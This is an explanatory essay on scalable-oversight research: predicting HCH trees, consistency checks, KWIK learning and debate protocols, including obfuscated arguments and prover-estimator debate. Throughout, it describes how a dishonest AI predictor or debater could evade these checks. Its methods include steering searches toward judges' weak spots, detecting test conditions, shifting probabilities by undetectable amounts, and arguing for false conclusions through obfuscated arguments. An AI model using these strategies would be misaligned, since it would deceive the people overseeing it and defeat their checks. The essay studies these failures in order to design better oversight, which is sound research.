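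A system that remembers its earlier answers can avoid being caught this way. After answering 7 at the root, it can answer 3 for the upper half instead of 2, then make each later answer fit the one before. It never contradicts itself during the search, although it would have in an earlier test. It must eventually make a false prediction about some step, where a good opponent will still beat it, but it can choose which step. The questions it receives reveal where the other predictor disagrees, so it can try to steer the search towards one of an imperfect opponent's mistakes, or towards a question Hugh finds hard to judge.

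The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a related way to defeat a consistency test. The organisation had proposed training an AI component called a reporter to answer questions about another system, and penalising it if its answers were consistent with many different versions of that system. Its counterexample was a reporter that checks whether the system is working as expected and behaves inconsistently if it isn't, which would let it avoid the penalty by detecting the unusual conditions of the test.

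Even after the earlier conversation is erased, as in cross-examination, a question can still suggest that a search is under way. For example, few users would ask how many 100-bit primes begin with 100100. A fixed function could have a special rule for such questions, but it would follow that rule whenever it received the same text, so we could discover its behaviour by asking the question in advance.

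The difficulty is the number of questions. Checking one split in the prime tree takes five predictor calls: one for the answer, one for the local step, two for the sub-answers and one for the result Hugh would reach from them. It takes none of Hugh's time, so we could check far more nodes than he could. But finding no contradictions in a random sample would still be weak evidence about a large tree, as it was when Hugh did the checking. Even if we checked three million splits and found none, the 100-bit tree could still contain about 10²⁴ contradictions.

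## Random human answers and small differences between predictors

So far we have assumed that Hugh always gives the same reply to the same text, but a real person may call a paragraph clear on Monday and confusing on Tuesday. Even an ideal predictor cannot predict with certainty which reply Hugh will give because, as Christiano noted in *active learning for opaque predictors*, past observations generally don't determine the next one. It can at best give the right probability for each reply. The descent then has to compare probabilities, and settling a dispute can take far more than one human answer.

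### Why two sampled answers are not enough

Suppose Hugh says parking will cost £20 on 70% of occasions and £25 on the rest. Two perfect predictors that each draw one answer at random from these probabilities will differ 42% of the time. The descent would then search for the source of the difference, even though both predictors have the same probabilities.

Matching answers can be just as misleading. Suppose A gives "yes" a probability of 50% and B gives it 100%. Their sampled answers will match half the time, as they would if B also gave it 50%, so we can't use the match rate to measure the difference between them.

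The predictors therefore have to output probabilities. We can compare these directly, but one answer from Hugh no longer decides which predictor is right. If A gives "yes" a 60% probability and B gives it 50%, a "yes" from Hugh favours A by only 6 to 5. We would need roughly 270 answers to pick the right predictor 95% of the time.

### How a difference spreads through the tree

Relative entropy measures how far apart two predictions are. If A gives each possible answer y the probability A(y), and B gives it B(y), the relative entropy is

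D(A‖B) = Σ A(y) log₂ (A(y) / B(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the extra log loss, in bits, that B can expect if the answers really follow A's probabilities. We will call it the divergence. If A gives "yes" 90% and B gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. The order matters, because swapping A and B gives 0.74 bits.

Now consider a whole run of the tree, in which copies of Hugh take N local steps one after another. At each step, a predictor gives a probability to what happens next, given the record so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole run. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the divergence between the predictors over whole runs is also a sum:

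D(whole run) = E[D(step 1)] + E[D(step 2)] + … + E[D(step N)].

E is the average over records, weighted by the probabilities A assigns them. This identity is the chain rule for relative entropy. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) prove it in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* by adding one step at a time.

The root answer is only part of the record of a run. Looking at the root alone lumps together all the runs that end in the same answer, which can hide a difference between the predictors but never create one. The root divergence is therefore no larger than the sum, as long as each predictor's root probabilities follow from its probabilities for the steps. If the root divergence is Δ, at least one step must have an expected divergence of Δ/N or more. (The application to the descent and the examples that follow are not from the paper.)

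Two predictors can disagree widely about the root's answer even if they differ only slightly at each step. Suppose Hugh's tree checks a contract with 1,000 clauses. A different copy of Hugh reads each clause and says whether he objects to it. The copies above pass on any objection they receive, and the root rejects the contract if anyone objected. A predicts that no copy will ever object. B predicts a 0.1% chance of an objection to each clause, independently of the others. At the root, A therefore predicts a 0% chance of rejection, while B predicts about 63%.

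If the tree keeps splitting the contract in half, the descent can compare probabilities at each level. The last column of the table shows how many answers without an objection it would take to favour A by 20 to 1, if somebody could ask Hugh the question directly.

| Clauses the question covers | B's chance of an objection | Divergence | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.44 bits | 3 |
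| 500 | 39.4% | 0.72 bits | 6 |
| 250 | 22.1% | 0.36 bits | 12 |
| 125 | 11.8% | 0.18 bits | 24 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0014 bits | 2,995 |

Three answers about the whole contract would be enough, but each requires a run of the whole tree. A real person can easily judge one clause, but then we need almost 3,000 answers. If B is right, the first objection will rule out A, but it will come after 1,000 answers on average. Asking about a different clause each time doesn't help, because every clause gives the same tiny amount of evidence. The descent saves nothing here, since 3,000 answers would cover three complete readings of the contract.

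Far fewer human answers are needed if the predictors disagree about only one clause. If B gives that clause a 63.2% chance of an objection and agrees with A about the other 999, the root predictions are the same as before, but the descent leads to a single clause with the full 1.44 bits, and three answers are enough. For the same difference at the root, the number of human answers needed can therefore range from a handful to the order of N, depending on how widely the difference is spread across the clauses.

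The root often shows less than the full difference between the predictors. Suppose the tree rejects the contract only if more than 510 copies object, and that A predicts a 50% chance of each objection while B predicts 52%. The chance of rejection is then about 25% under A and 73% under B. The divergence at the root is 0.70 bits, while the divergences at the steps add up to 1.16 bits. Telling 50% from 52% at a single clause, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 6,800 answers.

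These counts assume that Hugh's answers are independent, although the chain rule does not need that assumption because it conditions on everything that has already happened. Independence is plausible for copies of Hugh that cannot communicate, but a person who answers the same question 3,000 times will remember what he said. We could avoid this by asking 3,000 people once each, but that would sample their answers instead of Hugh's, which the predictors are supposed to predict.

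Larger steps would reduce N. If Hugh could read 125 clauses in one sitting, 24 answers would be enough, but each answer would take him much longer and he would be more likely to miss something.

### Learning the probabilities in advance

We could instead use human answers to learn Hugh's probabilities before a dispute arises. The forum post on predicting HCH from expert advice starts from this idea and relies on KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced this framework for learners that have to avoid mistakes.

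A KWIK learner receives questions one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each question, it either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know", in which case it receives the answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its predictions must be within ε of the truth. The number of times it outputs "I don't know" must also be limited.

If answers are never random and one of K hypotheses is correct, a learner needs to say "I don't know" at most K − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten customers, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The learner says "I don't know" only when the remaining pairs lead to different predictions about tonight's group. Each time, the outcome rules out at least one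 pair, so this happens at most 89 times.

Allowing a few mistakes would reduce the number of questions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) reports a limit of (m + 1)K^(1/(m+1)) questions for an algorithm that has K hypotheses and may make m mistakes. With 100 hypotheses, allowing one mistake lowers the limit from 99 to 20. But in a tree, one mistake can make the root answer wrong.

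When answers are random, no single answer rules out a hypothesis. Even estimating how often a coin lands heads, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, takes up to 738 tosses by the bound that Li and colleagues use. Their algorithm chooses between two predictors by adding up each one's squared error on the questions where the two differ noticeably, and eventually dropping the one with the larger total. Their formula gives about 3,300 human answers for an accuracy of 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

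With K predictors, the number grows in proportion to (K/ε²) ln(K/δ). Lattimore and colleagues prove the same bound for questions with more than two possible answers. They measure accuracy by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two predictions give to any set of answers. They describe the growth with K as a worst case that arises only if, at every step, just one predictor differs from the weighted average of them all. Malicious predictors could cause this by taking turns to disagree.

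The forum post applies this bound to K untrusted experts, one of which has the correct probabilities for Hugh. After about K/ε² human answers, ignoring logarithms, the combined system's predictions on single questions are within ε of the correct expert's. The trainers search for questions on which the system outputs "I don't know" until none are left, then stop updating it.

This is close to Taylor's original proposal, which she compared to KWIK learning in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. Both approaches require one of the predictors to be right. Li and colleagues left open what to do when none is right. According to Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, such guarantees are also hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or simple linear predictors.

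An accuracy of ε per question is also much less useful in a large tree. If each of N steps can be off by ε, the probabilities at the root can be off by as much as Nε. To keep the error at the root within 10 percentage points over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be 0.0001. The bound then requires on the order of 1/ε², or 100 million, human answers for each predictor.

Christiano suggested a way to limit the damage from rare bad answers. The system takes the lowest probability that any credible expert gives to each answer, then scales the results so they add up to 1. If a bad expert gives a disastrous answer a 0.1% chance and the good expert gives it zero, the combined prediction also gives it zero. But this protects only against overestimates. If Hugh objects to one clause in 1,000, an expert who predicts that he never objects can remove those objections from the combined prediction.

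### Answers that depend on one another

Even perfect probabilities for each question can give the wrong result when a tree combines the answers. In the forum post's example, a human H answers two questions, a and b, with 0 or 1. Either H(a) is 0 and H(b) is 1, or the other way round, so H(a) + H(b) is always 1. The AI system cannot distinguish the two cases, so it reasonably gives each answer a 50% chance of being 1. If it predicts the two answers separately and adds them, it gets 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.25.

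In the wedding example, a could be "Do you prefer driving to taking the train?" and b could be "Do you prefer taking the train to driving?" Hugh has a definite preference. The system can't predict which it is, but it should still predict that he won't say yes to both.

Asking Hugh only one of the questions can't reveal this error. Suppose his answers to a and b are each 0 or 1 and always add up to 1. A good predictor predicts only pairs that add up to 1, while a bad one predicts the answers as two independent coin tosses. Both give 50% to each possible answer to a, and likewise for b, so they do equally well whichever question Hugh answers and whatever he says.

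The chain rule assigns no divergence to a and one bit to b, because once we know the answer to a, the good predictor is certain about b and the bad one still gives 50%. But the copy of Hugh who receives b never sees the answer to a, and a query about that node doesn't include it. To find the error, we would have to ask Hugh both questions and compare his replies.

Some patterns involve many more answers. Suppose Hugh's replies to three questions always include an even number of yeses but are otherwise random. Any two replies look like separate coin tosses, so only someone who asks all three questions will notice the pattern. The same can happen with 1,000 questions, where any 999 replies look unrelated. (This example is not from the post.) The post's writer gave up on predicting large trees from untrusted advice because of patterns like these.

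The contract example avoids this problem because its randomness comes from Hugh, whose attention varies independently from one copy to the next. A predictor's uncertainty about Hugh, by contrast, concerns facts that are the same for every copy.

The post proposes building the tree out of the predictions instead. Each node uses a new version of Hugh, drawn at random from what the system believes about him. If the system doesn't know his favourite colour, two nodes that need it may get different answers. The tree becomes a collaboration among people who resemble Hugh but differ slightly in personality. The post's writer expected such a group to work well for most purposes if the system knew Hugh well enough for the differences to be small. Christiano was also optimistic about this approach, but pessimistic about predicting the original tree with all its correlations.

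This new target suits the descent better because the right probabilities at each node depend only on the text of that node's question, so one can test them by checking single questions. But small errors can still spread through the tree, and the number of human answers remains large.

The writer later came to doubt the ε bound. The argument requires predictors that make the best possible use of all the evidence, which no system with limited computing power can do. A malicious predictor could put all its effort into one group of questions and predict those exceptionally well. If those questions decided which predictors to keep, it could eliminate more honest rivals and then do harm elsewhere. The writer no longer knew what kind of analysis could establish the bound.

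### When the human makes a mistake

Hugh's answers can also vary because he makes mistakes. Suppose the disputed step has one right answer, and he misreads the question and gives a wrong one 10% of the time. If one predictor is good, the descent then removes it at most 10% of the time, whether the tree has 31 nodes or 10³⁰, because he can make this error only once. Someone who took all 1,000 steps of a run by hand with the same error rate would make about 100 mistakes.

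The 10% has to apply to the question that Hugh actually receives. A bad predictor can steer the descent towards a question he finds hard, so what matters is his error rate on the worst question the descent could reach, which may be much higher than his average.

A majority vote can reduce the risk. If three people each have a 10% chance of error and answer independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five people, the figure falls to 0.9%. But if 60% of people get a question wrong, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time.

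Voting also does little to reduce errors that people share. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from ambiguous wording that misleads everybody. Three votes then reduce the rate only to about 5.8%, so rewriting the question would help more than adding voters.

When Hugh's answers vary, we could define the tree so that every node uses the majority answer of 101 independent copies of him. If Hugh says yes to a question 60% of the time, the majority will be yes about 98% of the time. Most steps would then be almost certain, and the descent could work much as it does when Hugh never varies. Questions on which Hugh is evenly split would remain random. Nobody has to run the extra copies for the rest of the tree, but checking the disputed step now takes 101 human answers.

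### Mistakes inside the tree

Voting at the disputed step helps us choose the right predictor, but it doesn't correct mistakes that copies of Hugh make inside the tree. A good predictor's answer will include those mistakes. If each copy has a 1% chance of a serious error, and any error spoils the result, a group of ten fails almost 10% of the time, and a large tree would almost certainly fail.

In October 2016, Christiano used the name "reliability amplification" for the problem of turning a decision-maker that usually works into one that fails much less often. He proposed having three copies discuss a question and each suggest an action. Each then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails with a small probability ε, the probability that two or more fail is about 3ε². When only one fails, the other two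 can outvote it if they recognise each other's suggestions as good.

At best, this reduces an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. Using groups of three groups, and then groups of three of those, takes 27 copies per node and reduces the rate to about 2 in 10 trillion. In the ten-level tree of 1.1 billion nodes, the expected number of errors would fall from 11 million to about 0.0002. (This calculation is not Christiano's, and it assumes that errors are independent at every level.)

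Christiano pointed out that copies of a person are harder to combine than copies of a calculation, where all the correct results match. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers cannot recognise other good answers, voting cannot bring the error rate below 1%.

If a task takes several steps and three copies have different plans in mind, choosing one copy's first action may leave the others unable to continue if that copy fails later. The copies would first have to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out. Evaluating each other's suggestions also leaves them less time to think about the problem itself. And if the copy that fails is much cleverer than the others, it may persuade them to approve something harmful.

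Christiano thought that if this kind of voting didn't work well, failures spreading through the tree could be fatal to the whole approach. Voting also cannot correct the answer to a question that nearly every copy gets wrong.

### A theorem for random answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended their debate theorem to an oracle whose answers are random. As in the version with fixed answers, A defends a result and B looks for a mistake, but A now has to state probabilities:

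1. At each step of the program, A states the probability that the result will be yes.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result of the step is yes if this is no higher than A's probability.
3. B can stop the debate at any step and challenge A's probability. If the step is a question for the oracle, the verifier puts it to humans many times. A wins if the share of yeses is close enough to its probability, and otherwise B wins.
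4. If B never stops the debate, the result of the last step stands.

Adding the two random numbers prevents either side from choosing the result, because the sum is random as long as one of the numbers is. It also gives A and B a single run to argue about, which two separately sampled answers would not provide.

In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. The program searches for studies, leaves out those with clear flaws and analyses the rest. Suppose A predicts a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in one study, and B challenges this. The verifier asks human raters about that study alone, and A wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

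A dishonest A could try to shift every probability by too little for B to prove. As with the contract, 1,000 shifts of 0.1% can change the result completely. The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the program may be. If no oracle probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result must change by less than L times that amount. The paper calls this limit K, but we use K for the number of predictors.

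The examples in this table, which are not from the paper, show how L depends on the rule a program uses to combine 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Each value of L is for the probabilities at which that rule is most sensitive.

| Rule for the final result | L | L² |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one answer, chosen at random | about 1 | about 1 |
| Follow the majority | about 25 | about 640 |
| Say yes if any answer is yes | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

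The verifier needs on the order of L² human answers, all to one question. This number depends on the program's length only through L. For a program with T steps, this is a real saving only if L grows more slowly than √T. The majority rule fails this condition because its L grows in proportion to the square root of the number of answers. The rule in the last row, which the contract follows, is far worse.

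The program must give the right result more than two thirds of the time. The theorem gives a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness of 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. The 2/5 is the sum of 1/3 for the program's own errors, 1/150 for shifts too small to catch and 3/50 for unlucky samples. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between completeness and soundness. The majority result of about 130 independent debates would be right 99% of the time.

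The constant factor in "order L²" is large. With L equal to 1, the protocol as printed in the paper requires about 20 million human answers to settle one challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof, with somewhat different constants, and they advise readers to trust that version where the two differ. They were trying to show how the number of answers grows with L, and a practical system might need far fewer.

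With L equal to 1, the proof also requires an honest A's estimates to be within 1/1,200 of the true probabilities at every step. *How to Avoid Debate* questions whether we can expect two AI models to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful. It begins the study of proofs that need only one model.

As in HCH, whatever the humans tend to say counts as correct, so B cannot win a challenge by showing that most raters missed a real flaw in a caffeine study.

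## When no one can say which sub-answer is wrong

A good predictor must correctly answer the question at every node the descent could reach. But a predictor can answer a question correctly without being able to answer its parts. For example, it might determine that a number isn't prime without being able to find its factors.

### Knowing the whole but not the parts

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether 91 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a divisor between 2 and 9, because 10 × 10 is already more than 91. Hugh asks one copy whether any number from 2 to 5 divides 91, and another whether any number from 6 to 9 does. They keep halving their ranges until each copy has a single number to try. The copy that tries 7 finds that 7 × 13 is 91, so the right answer at the root is that 91 is not prime. (This example is not from the literature.)

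Predictor A takes a shortcut, using the fact that dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1 if p is an odd prime. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so A correctly answers that 91 is not prime, but the test doesn't produce a divisor. Predictor B wrongly answers that 91 is prime and that neither range contains a divisor. Both predictors correctly predict how Hugh splits the ranges.

A can determine that at least one half contains a divisor, but it has to guess which. If it guesses 2 to 5, the descent moves there and A can no longer win. If A then names one of those four numbers as a divisor, Hugh finds that it isn't one, and if A answers that none of them is, it contradicts its earlier answer. Either way, the procedure removes A and accepts B's wrong answer. A wins only if it guesses correctly at all three splits, which happens one time in eight.

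With eight numbers, A could try them all. It couldn't do this for RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Hugh's search for a divisor would take about 1,024 splits. If A guessed at each split, it would get them all right about once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts.

A can predict every step Hugh would take in that enormous tree, including how he splits each range, and it can do any single division he would do. It still isn't a good predictor, because it can't give the answers for the ranges, which would require being able to factor RSA-2048.

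A doesn't improve its chances by giving the most likely answer to each sub-question. If Hugh split the numbers from 2 to 9 into four ranges, A would assign each range a 75% chance of containing no divisor, so it would answer "no" four times. B gives the same four answers. Since A still answers that 91 is not prime, the self-consistency rule would remove A without anyone asking Hugh anything.

The descent has this problem when a question is easy but its parts are hard. Some trees, such as the prime-counting tree, don't have it because their sub-questions are no harder than the question at the root. Anyone with a fast way to count the primes up to a given number can also count the 100-bit primes that begin with 100100, by subtracting one count from another.

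### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described the same difficulty in AI debate and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. In a recursive debate, one AI system defends an answer by splitting it into sub-claims. Its opponent picks a sub-claim to dispute, the defender splits that one, and they continue until they reach a claim a human can judge. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but only a few steps are false and neither debater can find them. The honest opponent can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

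In their example, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It picks a number X so that a prime factor seems equally likely on either side, then argues that there is none below X and none above it. The honest debater argues that a reliable test shows RSA-2048 isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test works. When the honest debater says that one of its opponent's two claims must be false, the dishonest one can reply that some step in the proof must be false too, though it can't say which.

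The two situations look almost the same to a judge who checks steps at random, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that a flaw in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried about a general strategy in which the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It then argues that the sub-claim is true and implies its answer.

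Formal logic gives an example. Suppose a debater argues for the false conclusion that 91 is prime, and let P be the statement that a hidden coin landed heads. The debater claims P and "if P, then 91 is prime." If the coin landed heads, the second claim is false. If it landed tails, the first claim is false, but the second is true because logicians treat an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false, and nobody can tell which without seeing the coin.

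The debater can then split both claims again by using two more hidden coins, Q and R:

1. If Q, then P.
2. If claim 1 is true, then P.
3. If R, then "if P, then 91 is prime."
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if P, then 91 is prime."

| P | Q | R | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true or false | true | 3 |
| true | true or false | false | 4 |
| false | true | true or false | 1 |
| false | false | true or false | 2 |

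Each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument would contain 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 would be true.

### The debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while testing debate with people. Two debaters argued about a physics problem, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, in front of a judge who knew less physics than they did. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

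The researchers had already changed the rules to stop several other tricks. They made the debaters state their claims and objections in a fixed format, then carried one disputed claim into the next round to prevent evasion. They also added cross-examination to stop debaters from changing what they had meant by an earlier statement. A teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for a copy of the debater. These changes didn't solve the obfuscation problem, because a debater can commit to every detail of an obfuscated argument in advance and the opponent still won't be able to find the flaw.

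As far as the researchers could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without looking at every node.

Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Two honest trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest gap between the debaters' probabilities at the bottom of these trees was about 100% against 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

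In these exploratory experiments, Barnes and Christiano showed that skilled people can construct obfuscated arguments about physics. They published only examples and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their work doesn't show how often such arguments would succeed. They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw in it, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong.

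### Who chooses the split

The dishonest side in a debate can choose a confusing split, but in the descent Hugh chooses how to split the question. To defend its claim that 91 is prime with the hidden coin, B would have to predict that Hugh, when asked whether 91 is prime, will ask about a coin. A predicts that he will ask about divisors. Because they disagree about his local step, the descent stops there and the procedure asks Hugh. He doesn't ask about the coin, so B loses after one human answer.

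B can still benefit from hard sub-questions that arise naturally. In the original example with 91, Hugh asked about divisors because that is how he checks whether a number is prime. Nobody was trying to confuse anyone, and B only had to keep answering "no."

Leaving the choice to Hugh also has a disadvantage, because an honest predictor has to defend its answer through his sub-questions even if it knows an easier way. An honest debater can instead look for an argument whose parts it understands, such as the remainder test. If Hugh knew about that test, he would ask for the remainder of 2⁹⁰, every sub-question would be easy, and A would win. How often the descent fails in this way therefore depends on how closely Hugh's methods match what the predictors know.

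The match may be poor. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often trust an answer because of experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, so an argument the layperson could follow may be very different from the expert's own reasons. Similarly, a predictor could learn the answer to a hard question from patterns in its training data and still be unable to answer the simpler questions Hugh would ask. Language models have already done this with trivia.

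The problem also affects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a method for training predictors of HCH. As Barnes described IDA on the podcast AXRP (2021), one model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks, and another learns to imitate the person working with the first model's help. After enough repetitions, a single model should imitate a large HCH tree. According to a reply in the comments on *Debate update*, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in IDA is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. We can't always tell whether such a tree has reached the right answer without unpacking all of it.

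### Exposing a bluff with a planted question

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 forum post, describes obfuscation as a failure to admit ignorance. In its setup, an AI system can answer "yes," "no" or "I don't know." When asked whether a given range contains a factor of RSA-2048, an honest system would answer "I don't know," while a dishonest one would answer "no" for every range.

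Recursive debate loses its main advantage when no one can say which sub-answer is wrong. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a human would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each of them. If the opponent knows which step is wrong, the debaters write out only the original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 that explain the disputed one. If the opponent doesn't know, it may have to go through the explanation of every step, which is about a million steps in total.

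The post suggests that the opponent could instead test whether the debater knows what it claims to know. The opponent chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the debater whether the product has a prime factor in a certain range. Since the opponent knows the factors, it can prove when the answer is wrong.

We could use planted questions like this in the descent to test a predictor that says "no" to every range. But the debater must not be able to tell the planted questions from the real ones, or it could say "I don't know" to the planted ones and keep bluffing on the rest. Christiano had a similar worry when he wanted to invent questions for Hugh that looked real.

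Some problems don't allow planted questions. For the kind of puzzle that cryptocurrency miners solve, even producing one puzzle with its solution is hard. In the comments, someone replying for the project admitted to not knowing how to define when two questions are similar enough for failure on one to be evidence about the other.

A commenter hoped that obfuscation might be possible only in circumstances we can recognise, because the dishonest side has to spread the chance of error over many different claims. The reply was that weak forms are probably common. When someone asks for the best of something, further work might always turn up a better answer, but an opponent with more computing power can usually settle such a dispute. The search for a prime factor is harder because there is no useful partial result short of finding one.

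### Asking only for probabilities

If the opponent can't find the false sub-claim, the rules could require it only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed such a protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, judges how plausible it is:

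1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach a claim that a human can judge.

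Alice gains when Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named and loses when it is wrong in the other direction. In the last round, the human's judgment determines which way it was wrong. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its sub-claims. The stakes rise every round, so an honest Alice who loses some early rounds can win back more than she lost when a later round exposes Bob's false estimates.

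The example of 91 shows why this helps. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime and supports this with eight sub-claims, one for each number from 2 to 9, that the number does not divide 91. Bob knows that one sub-claim is false but not which, so he gives each a probability of 7/8. If Alice doesn't know either, she can only pick one at random. Suppose she says that Bob's probability for it is too low. She gains 1/8 if the sub-claim is true and loses 7/8 if it is false, so her average gain is 7/8 × 1/8 − 1/8 × 7/8 = 0, and Bob loses nothing on average even though he hasn't found the divisor.

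But a dishonest Bob can do the same to a correct argument. Suppose the number is 89, which is prime, so all eight of Alice's sub-claims are true. Bob says 89 is not prime and again gives each sub-claim a probability of 7/8. He is completely wrong about the main question, but off by only 1/8 on any sub-claim Alice might choose. In an argument about a number as large as RSA-2048, his error on each sub-claim would be far too small to detect.

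#### What stability means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this problem with a condition called ρ-stability. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each sub-answer from the truth with probability at most ε changes the combined result with probability at most ρε, however the changes are correlated. When ρ is small, rare errors in the sub-answers can only rarely change the result.

The argument about 89 has a ρ of 8, because a single false sub-claim would change the result. A claim that most studies find a drug effective can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies support it, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

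The changes don't have to be independent. Bob could say that there is a 4% chance that a quarter of the supporting studies are all wrong, without saying which quarter. This would lower his probability for each study by only one percentage point, but his probability for the majority would fall by four. (This example is not from the paper.)

The corrected definition allows for this because it limits the change in each sub-claim's own probability. The earlier version used conditional probabilities, which depend on what is true of the other sub-claims. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and helped fix it.

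#### Which guarantee needs it

Completeness holds only under two conditions, since an honest Alice can be sure of her reward only if she has a stable split and can answer all the sub-claims. Soundness doesn't depend on either condition. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who does well enough on average to make dishonesty unprofitable, even if her splits are unstable and her sub-claims are obfuscated. The protocol therefore rejects some right answers to avoid rewarding wrong ones.

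Alice can search for a stable split and needs only one. In Hugh's tree, she would have to use his split even if it was unstable and she knew a better one.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on Bob's computing effort grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims Alice makes at a time. With ten sub-claims, the 2^(3q) factor alone is about a billion. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing him requires the true answers, so in practice developers would have to find him through training. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work in the comments but didn't think it should change people's views much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts.

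### Picking a sub-claim at random

The protocol in Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which Chen and Brown-Cohen also worked on, does not ask Bob for probabilities at all. It works as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. Her answers must add up to the result she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive that result is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses.
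3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Suppose Alice says that most of 99 papers support a claim, because 66 of them do. If most don't, then at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding an error, which is slightly more than a quarter. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would be enough to change the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive.

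The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. For the true sub-answers, it equals the ρ in the definition of stability. To find it, Bob gives each of Alice's sub-answers a weight of zero or more. If reversing a set of sub-answers would change the result, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Bob chooses the weights with the smallest total, which is ρ, and then picks each sub-answer with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

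This works because, if Alice's result is wrong, correcting all her false sub-answers would change it. Those sub-answers therefore have a combined weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to know how the sub-answers combine, but not which ones are false.

This table applies the definition to 99 sub-claims. The last two rows are not from the paper.

| Rule and Alice's claim | False answers needed to make her result wrong | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer |
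|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 17 | about 4 | at least 26% |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| Majority, all 99 true | 50 | about 2 | at least 51% |
| Every sub-claim must be true, and all 99 are | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

Bob's chance of finding the error also depends on which false answer Alice defends. If she wrongly says that 91 is prime and rules out all eight possible divisors at once, only her sub-claim about 7 is false, so ρ is 8 and Bob has a one in eight chance of picking it. But if she wrongly says that 89 has a divisor, she must say which half of the range contains it, then which half of that half. Bob can follow her answers to a number that doesn't divide 89, so ρ is 1 at every split. This makes false claims that something exists easy to check, while a false claim that nothing exists can depend on many sub-claims of which only one is false.

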